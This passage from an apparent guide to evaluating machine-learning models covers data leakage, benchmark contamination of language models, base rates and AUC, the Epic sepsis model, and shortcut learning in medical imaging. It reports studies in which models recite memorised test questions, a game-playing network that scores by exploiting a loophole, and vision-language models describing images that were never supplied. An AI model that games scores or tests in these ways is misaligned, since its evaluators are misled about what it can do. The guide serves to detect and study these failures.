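Choosing inputs using the test data can produce a good score from pure noise. For example, an analyst might have 1,000 facts about each of 100 patients, all unrelated to attendance, such as the results of coin tosses. A typical fact will match the outcome for about 50 patients, but the best of the 1,000 will match it for about 66. If the analyst picks that fact using all 100 patients and only then sets aside 20 of them as a test set, it will be right for about 13 of the 20. On new patients, it would be right half the time.

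An analyst can fix most of these mistakes mechanically, by splitting the records by patient and by date before doing anything else to them, and by searching for duplicates. Illegitimate inputs are harder to deal with, because deciding whether an input is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject. Kapoor and Narayanan don't subdivide them for this reason. A record of blood-pressure drugs is useless for finding new patients, who are not yet taking any, but would be a reasonable input for a model that predicts strokes among people under treatment. The data are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't use a statistical test on them to determine which use is acceptable.

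### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of errors in machine-learning research across 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported leakage, which affected 294 papers in total. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* keeps a running list, which at its latest count, in May 2024, had grown to 41 reviews in 30 fields, covering 648 papers. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had problems. The totals don't show what share of all papers have leakage, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. They probably understate the number of faulty papers in those fields, since most reviewers read the papers without examining the code. In 2023 AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reported that a cancer study published in *Nature* in 2020 had been cited more than 600 times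 before anyone discovered leakage in it.

Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil wars to find out how leakage affects a field's conclusions. Several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a simple formula that political scientists had used for decades. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four of the 12, the same four that claimed the complex models were better. All four had appeared in leading journals.

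Three of the errors involved imputation, or filling gaps in the data with estimates. One team filled the gaps in the training and test data together, so information passed between the two. Two more papers wrongly reused a dataset with its gaps already filled. The fourth paper used inputs that stood in for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other paper, their lead in area under the curve fell from 0.14 to 0.01. This measures how well a model ranks cases; guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Leakage had inflated the simple models' scores too, but it helped the complex models more because they pick up false patterns more easily.

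Nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a form of 21 questions about how they separated their data, why each input is legitimate and why the test cases suit the claim. They tried the form on the four faulty papers and concluded that it would have exposed every error. That is a favourable test, since they already knew the errors. Researchers can also answer the questions wrongly, and a reviewer without the code and data cannot check the answers.

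### Test questions in a language model's training data

Contamination is a form of leakage in which a benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data. Outsiders can rarely search a language model's training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

One method is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score falls. GSM8K is a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites one study in which changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores, and another in which models that did well on GSM8K did badly on a newly released Hungarian school exam. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues conclude that contamination has probably helped to raise GSM8K scores over the years.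 The comparison is less reliable the more the old and new questions differ, since a model may do worse on a Hungarian exam because the exam is harder.

A second method is to test the model only on problems newer than its training data. LiveCodeBench allows this for programming by collecting problems from three contest websites and recording when each one appeared. As *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out, a recent date doesn't guarantee that a problem is new to the model, because a problem posted today may closely resemble one from ten years ago.

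The most direct evidence that a model has already seen a test is that it can recite the questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in May 2025, neither model completed any question exactly. Longer excerpts make this test less reliable, because a model can guess the last few words of some questions without having seen them. Given 80% of each question, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and 5% of the new benchmark.

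This contamination had already misled researchers. Several groups had found that Qwen's mathematics scores rose after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers, even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues tested the finding on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its scores on these problems, but random rewards did not. This experiment alone would not explain the earlier gains, because long sums differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Together with the recall results, though, it makes a strong case that the random rewards had mostly helped Qwen to retrieve answers it had already memorised.

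Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) have since found recall on a larger scale. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they examined four public base models, language models that have had only the first stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full with its answer and the question appeared nowhere in the input. By this standard, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K. It also copied a spelling mistake, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

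Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. ERNIE's adjusted score is a lower bound, because the method counts every question ERNIE recited as one it would have failed. The score casts doubt on ERNIE's first place but doesn't show that ERNIE is the worst of the four. On HumanEval, ERNIE solved all 164 problems but recited 158 of them, so its adjusted score was 6 out of 164, or 3.7%, the highest this method allowed. On GSM8K, it correctly answered about 86% of the questions it did not recite, although some of those may also have been in its training data.

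Even a strict test of recall can produce false alarms and misses. All four models appeared to leak between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, but that benchmark is built from pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that has seen one sentence of a pair can write the other without having memorised it. Qin and colleagues also warn that a count of zero doesn't prove the training data were clean.

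*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much prior exposure to test questions raises a model's score, using 2,048 new programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that appeared nowhere in the task, so a model without that fact could only guess. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another copy on the rest, then compared the two copies on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from about 25%. The models still got most of the tasks wrong, even though each fact had appeared 64 times in training. The size of the gain depends on Singh's settings, which included applying the extra training at less than half strength, so it shouldn't be subtracted from other models' scores. The more useful finding is that the gain persisted, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, when Singh reworded the tasks. Rewording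 an old benchmark is therefore not enough to make it clean, because the questions also need new answers.

### Whether the test cases resemble the ones to come

Even a test set with no leakage may not represent the patients the model will be used on. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays but did not generalize to another's, because the two hospitals produced their images slightly differently. A buyer can ask where and when the developer collected the test cases, which cases it left out and how common the condition was in the test set, and then compare the answers with the place where people will use the model.

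Populations are rarely exactly identical. For data collected over time, Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a stable pattern linking inputs to outcomes can be enough. The clinic could test for this by training the model on appointments up to June and scoring it separately on July, August and September. A score that falls from month to month suggests that the pattern is changing and next year's score will be lower still.

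### Base rates

The base rate is the share of cases in a population that have the condition. When it is low, a test can be right about most people and wrong about most of those it flags. If 1% of 10,000 patients are ill, a test that detects 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones will flag 90 ill patients and 990 healthy ones.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
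| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who set off an alarm, here 90 out of 100. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who don't, here 8,910 out of 9,900. Both are 90%. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. Eleven of every twelve alarms are false because healthy patients outnumber ill ones 99 to 1.

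If π is the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

If 10% of patients were ill, the same test would have a precision of 50%. So a company can correctly report a respectable precision from a specialist ward, where the condition is common, while a general clinic can correctly find that most of the alarms are false.

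The test's accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. A program that always answers "healthy" scores 99% but finds nobody who is ill. Accuracy ranks the program higher because it counts a miss and a false alarm equally. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 19, as in the earlier threshold example, the test does 990 + 10 × 19 = 1,180 units of harm and the program does 100 × 19 = 1,900. The test does less harm whenever a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

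Most medical models produce a risk score instead of a yes or no, so sensitivity and specificity depend on where the hospital sets the threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every possible threshold from the highest score to the lowest. The table above gives one point on such a curve, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.9. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half.

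The test in the table gives only two scores, alarm and no alarm. It ranks a random pair correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and ties with probability 0.18. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The program that always answers "healthy" ties on every pair, so its AUC is only 0.5, even when the disease is rare and its accuracy is high. But the calculation doesn't include the base rate, so the test's AUC is 0.90 whether its precision is 50% or 8.3%. A hospital therefore can't use the AUC to find out how many false alarms its nurses will answer.

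### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model.

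Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against 38,455 stays in their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the university's account of their 2021 study. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Its accuracy was therefore about 80%, whereas answering "no sepsis" every time would have been 93% accurate.

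Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the difference to how Epic had defined sepsis. The developers had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had in effect learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh called Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

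The first version's inputs also leaked doctors' suspicions to the model, because they included antibiotics, which doctors usually order when they already suspect an infection. To measure how much the model relied on such clues, a later study gave it only the data from before patients received tests or treatment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model then did no better than a coin toss. This result matters most for the model's purpose, because an early warning has to come before the doctor suspects an infection.

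Michigan's patients were not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 cases in all and found an AUC of 0.65, but performance varied so much between sites that no single score from the vendor could have described them all. Part of the variation followed a pattern, with the model doing worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

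Epic released a second version in November 2022. It retrains on each hospital's own records and, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, predicts sepsis as defined by clinical criteria instead of a billing code. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The corrected target and local training seem to have improved the model's predictions.

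Most of its alarms are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. Two of the sites show the effect of the base rate. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but a precision of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 0.85 and a precision of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. An alarm counts as correct in these figures if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours.

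Two features of the study could have made the new model look better than it is. First, Wong and colleagues left out patients who became septic in their first hour without having had a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Second, the clinical definition of sepsis requires that doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt doctors to order them, which would make the forecast count as correct. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch.

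In a statement that Vaidya reported for TechTarget, an Epic spokesperson responded to the meta-analysis by saying that most of the studies had tested the company's first-generation models. That is true of the sepsis results. But by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, had the second.

### How far chance can move a score

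A model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly might have scored 78% or 82% on another 500 of the same kind. This variation is sampling error. For a share *p* of right answers on *n* independent questions, a 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 500, the square root is 0.0179 and the margin is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points either way. If testers repeated this many times with new questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The formula applies only to independent questions, and 500 questions that share passages or diagrams provide less information than 500 independent ones.

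When a condition is rare, even a large test set can contain too few cases of it to measure performance precisely. The imaginary test above had 10,000 patients, but its sensitivity depends on the 100 who were ill, so the margin of error on that 90% is about 6 percentage points. One of the civil-war papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. It reported an AUC of 0.85 and concluded that its model beat the alternatives. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC and found no significant difference between the model and any of the four alternatives.

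Comparing two models requires looking at their individual answers. Suppose model A gets 80% of 500 questions right and model B gets 83% of the same questions right, a difference of 15 questions. Only the questions that exactly one model got right matter for the comparison. If B alone was right on 25 and A alone on 10, two equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. If the counts were 70 and 55, they would produce it about 20% of the time. The overall scores are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to publish results question by question.

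Testing many models and picking the best adds another kind of luck. If 20 models all have a true rate of 80% and their errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 83% on 500 questions. A developer who picks that model and reports 83% has used the test set to choose it, so the test set is no longer fully independent of the model. On a new test set, the model would score about 80%. The same can happen when a whole field competes on one benchmark for years, although the effect is weaker when the models tend to fail on the same questions.

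Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the civil-war research, 9 of the 12 papers had neither. An interval would not have corrected the results of the papers with leakage, though. The formula accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen, so a contaminated test with a million questions would still give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

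### A checklist for a reported score

The order matters here, because a failure at one of the early steps can make the later calculations pointless.

1. Find out who made the test set, and whether the people who built the model could see it or try several models on it.
2. Confirm that the developers split the data by person and by date before they filled gaps, balanced classes or chose inputs.
3. For each input, ask someone who knows the work whether it would exist at the moment of the forecast. Remove the doubtful ones, retrain and see how far the score falls.
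4. For a language model, write new questions with new answers and compare the scores. Then give the model the beginnings of old questions and see whether it can finish them.
5. Compare the test cases with those where people will use the system, including the base rate and any exclusions.
6. Score some trivial baselines on the same cases, such as always giving the commonest answer, a formula with two or three inputs, and whatever people do now.
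7. Fill in the four cells of alarms and outcomes, using the local base rate and the threshold that people will use. Work out the precision and the number of alarms a day, and weigh the two kinds of mistake by their costs.
8. Calculate an interval for the score and another for its lead over the best baseline. If the condition is rare, base the interval for sensitivity on the number of people who have it.
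9. Run the system on new local cases without showing anyone its output, and repeat steps 6 to 8 on the results.

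## Finding out which features of the data produce the right answers

A model can score well on a clinic's own patients and still depend on something that will change when the clinic buys a new scanner. The usual cause is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but not in general. Unlike leaked information, a shortcut is often still present in real use, but it no longer correlates with the right answer. A held-out test set from the same source contains the same correlation, so it can't expose the problem.

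### Two features that fit the data equally well

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its sickest patients can't walk to the X-ray department, so staff X-ray them with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. In the training data, every patient with pneumonia has both a shadow on the lung and the mark, and nobody else has either. A second hospital uses its portable machine for different patients. The model's forecast is *a* × shadow + *b* × mark, and the table shows three possible pairs of weights.

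| X-ray | Shadow | Mark | Pneumonia | *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training, healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second hospital, ill | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second hospital, healthy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In training, the squared error is (*a* + *b* − 1)² for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. Any two weights that add up to 1 bring the loss to zero, so we can't use the loss to choose between these models. At the second hospital, the first model is right about everyone and the second is wrong about everyone.

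The model that training produces depends on details that have nothing to do with medicine. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes them equally, and both end at 0.5. But if the mark is very bright and the software records it as 3 instead of 1, each step changes *b* three times as much as *a*. Training then ends at *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, and the mark contributes 0.9 of the forecast for an ill patient.

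Real features seldom match the label perfectly, which can make the problem worse. If the shadow gives the right answer for 85% of the training patients and the mark for 95%, minimising the loss pushes the model towards using the mark.

### Clever Hans, the horse photographs and the tanks

Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how careful examination showed that Hans was reading subtle expressions on the questioner's face. He failed when he couldn't see the face, but asking more questions in the usual way would not have revealed that he relied on it, because it was always in view.

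Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar case in image recognition. They compared a neural network with an older type of model on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately, but about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner naming their source, and the older model relied on it. Cutting out the tag weakened that model's decision and hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The collection had been public for years before anyone noticed the tags.

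Textbooks and talks often illustrate shortcuts with a story that is probably false, in which an army neural network meant to find tanks learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and the telltale feature, and finds no primary source for any of them. The story probably began at a talk in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a tank detector had only learned brightness. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his suggestion. The essay also corrects a newer popular example, a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its makers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

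### X-ray models that learned the hospital

Medical imaging offers better evidence. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The records listed pneumonia for 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. A model trained on images from both places had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval, 0.885, is well below 0.931.

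Ranking patients only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above the NIH, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two-hospital test. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without, the published counts imply that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH roughly 73% of the time. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital and count as ties, each worth half, which brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each, so a network predicting pneumonia could easily use this pattern. They also assembled training sets in which pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Models trained on these sets did better on held-out images from the two hospitals than models trained on equal rates, but they had no such advantage on images from Indiana.

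The first models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays could use an even stronger shortcut. Many developers took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models the same way, with positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative images from the NIH. The models did well on held-out images, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. So did models trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region.

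Developers can look for such differences before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each measure one suspected shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast, to test whether it alone predicts the label. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A systematic review a year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists shortcut learning as a major reason.

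### A true pattern that would have been dangerous to use

A pattern can hold at every hospital and still mislead anyone who acts on it. In the 1990s, researchers compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. One method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recounts in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and because doctors consider them high-risk, hospitals often admitted them straight to intensive care. The treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

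Suppose 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die under intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model trained on the records will correctly forecast a 5% risk of death for these patients. If a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a forecast below 8%, four times as many asthmatics will die. Testing the model at another hospital would not reveal this danger if that hospital also gives asthmatics intensive care.

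Neural networks were the most accurate models in the comparison, but the researchers judged them too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. Caruana (2017) reasons in *Transparent ML* that the networks had probably learned the asthma pattern too, in a form nobody could read. Engineers might have removed that one pattern, but they would not have known what else to look for. A later readable model also predicted lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease.

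### Removing the input that should matter

The easiest way to look for a shortcut is to remove the input that should determine the answer. If a model can still diagnose a patient without the X-ray, some of its score comes from other information.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models that answer questions about text and images, both with and without the images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without. On questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, it scored 86.6% and 82.9%. Many of these questions include a written case history, which may be enough for a legitimate diagnosis, so the researchers selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 still answered 37.7% of them correctly without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When the researchers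 replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to 20%, so GPT-5 had been using clues in the original wrong options. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, as a doctor would want.

Newer models did much the same. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. That share can be high even if a model is only guessing. A model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions with the images, and 50% by guessing without them, keeps 71% of its accuracy. But a small language model that can't process images, trained on the text of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat the leading models on held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10%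 on average. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that nobody had supplied, leading models confidently described what was in the image more than 60% of the time.

The wording of the prompt also affects the test's results. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Developers who screen questions this way will therefore miss some that a model can answer without the image.

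A high score without images shows that a model can pass the benchmark without them, but not that it ignores an image when it has one. A large drop in score when images are removed doesn't prove that the model diagnoses soundly either. Removing an X-ray removes the lungs and the hospital's mark together, so both the good and the bad model in the two-feature table would fail.

### Changing one thing at a time

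A more precise test changes only the suspected shortcut. X-rays carry letters marking the left or right side of the body, and the style of these letters differed between DeGrave and colleagues' positive and negative collections. The researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, which multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million. Because pasting in any patch could change the model's output, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect. The experiment shows that the letters can change the answer, but one pair of images can't show how often they do. The test also requires someone to suspect the letters first.

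Researchers can reverse the test by changing the medical evidence and checking whether the answer changes to match. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available systems whether an X-ray showed a given condition, then swapped in another patient's X-ray. One system answered yes to every question. Four systems did use the image, but when the swap reversed the correct answer, they changed only 48–60% of the answers they had originally got right. Some of those changes had nothing to do with the condition, since the four systems also changed 18–26% of their right answers when the correct answer stayed the same.

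Gu and colleagues made a similar swap on 40 questions, replacing each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign of brittle associations. But a model that ignored the image would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 16.7%, so GPT-5 was using many of the images. The new images may also have been harder to read.

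Swapping a whole image changes the patient, the scanner and much else. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, altered much less. They used software to erase a polyp, tumour or other lesion and fill the space with plausible tissue. For comparison, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their measure is

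$$\text{gap} = P(\text{model denies the finding} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{model denies it} \mid \text{control edit})$$

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that reacts only to signs of editing. A perfect model scores 1.

The nine commercial models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They were right about 83–89% of the images with lesions, but they also reported the finding in 41–62% of images from which the software had erased it. They were not answering from the question alone, because when Gurram and colleagues showed them a plain grey image, none reported a finding and all requested a better picture. This test gave them that option and the one in *Mirage* did not, so the result doesn't show that newer models have stopped describing missing images.

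Some of the erasures were poor. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36. On the other 20, the models reported it 43% of the time, with a 95% interval of 32% to 56%. The problem therefore remains when the poor erasures are excluded, though the sample is small and other radiologists were still reading the images. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026), the most recent models were usually good at a different visual task, judging whether medical images were correctly aligned, though none exceeded 75% when the images showed contours.

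A small model that Gurram and colleagues trained on edited images wrongly detected only 9.6% of the erased lesions, but it did no better than the model they had started from on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames. Each pair came from one patient, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. A later version, trained on both edited and unedited frames, did much better on such pairs from a new hospital.

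### New sites and subgroups

Testing at a new site can reveal shortcuts nobody has thought of, because many of them stop working there. A lower score does not identify the cause, though, because patients, equipment and the way staff record diagnoses may all differ. To check whether differences in labelling explained the gap in performance, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

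A good score at a new hospital can be misleading too. Networks recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals as well as at the ones they were trained on. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model can use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that one of their models' shortcuts, the position of the patient's shoulders, worked across both collections of X-rays. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease.

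Scoring subgroups separately can reveal problems that a pooled score hides. Zech and colleagues' combined model had an AUC of 0.931 on both hospitals together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Recognising the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within it. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, a language model that saw only the questions scored 91.8% on a set in which the condition was always present, where always answering yes would have scored 100%. The model scored 46.4% on a nearly balanced set.

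Errors can also depend on the wording of the question. Gurram and colleagues found that the commercial models reported 27% of erased polyps when asked about a polyp and 52% when asked about any abnormality, although in the second case the images might have contained another abnormality.

We can score a model on a subgroup only if someone has recorded which examples belong to it. Sorting the horse photographs by tag would probably have shown that the older classifier relied on the tags, but someone had to notice the tags first. Differences in scores between small groups can also be due to chance.

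### Explanation methods and their limits

Explanation methods can suggest shortcuts that people have not thought of. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect the output. Such maps led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the source tag, and DeGrave and colleagues to the letters and shoulders. Reading maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar ones. The program revealed that the neural network, which had looked sound on the horses, was recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue border that software had added to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the maps themselves.

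A map can look convincing and have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. If a map barely changes, it mostly reflects the picture, as an outline drawing would. In the two-feature example, a map based on gradients is the pair of weights (*a*, *b*), so it has to change when the weights do. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that maps from the method Lapuschkin and colleagues had used still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised. Lapuschkin and colleagues' conclusion about the tag does not depend on the maps, however, because they confirmed it by cutting the tag out and pasting it in.

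*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. On specially designed tasks, two common methods both passed, so the test could not be used to choose between them. Some newer classifiers are designed to be easier to explain. The maps from one such model, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), change greatly when its weights are randomised, which is evidence that the maps depend on what the model has learned. People still have to work out what a highlighted region means, since a bright patch over the lung could mark a shadow or a difference in exposure.

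Language models can also explain their answers in words, but Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real images and descriptions of missing ones. Stricter grading can detect some of the difference. When *OpenMedReason* (2026) graded models' reasoning against checklists, replacing the images with blanks cut accuracy by about a quarter and reasoning scores by 30–51%. A system's confidence can't replace these tests, because Lotfinia and colleagues found that the systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region a radiologist had marked.

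### When a shortcut is acceptable

Some shortcuts don't need fixing. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) argues that whether a model is correct depends on its use. The pneumonia model is right for an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care, but it needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment. The insurer's forecast doesn't change the care patients receive, so the pattern it relies on still holds.

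Lapuschkin and colleagues describe an even clearer case, a network that played a pinball video game without using the flippers. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept crossing a high-scoring switch. A real machine would have shut down after a few nudges, but the strategy worked very well in the video game and would keep working until someone updated the software.

This reply is sound when the conditions really are fixed and the shortcut helps with the decision at hand. The hospital shortcut would help someone sort a mixed pile of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but it doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, who already knows where the patient is and needs to distinguish between patients in the same building. Conditions can also change without anyone thinking of it as a change. Altering how the software padded the aeroplane pictures strongly affected the network's output, and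 an engineer might do that in routine maintenance. A team that has seen only the accuracy figure wouldn't know about the border, so it would have no reason to retest the model after each update.

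## Deciding whether a benchmark score shows the ability it is named after

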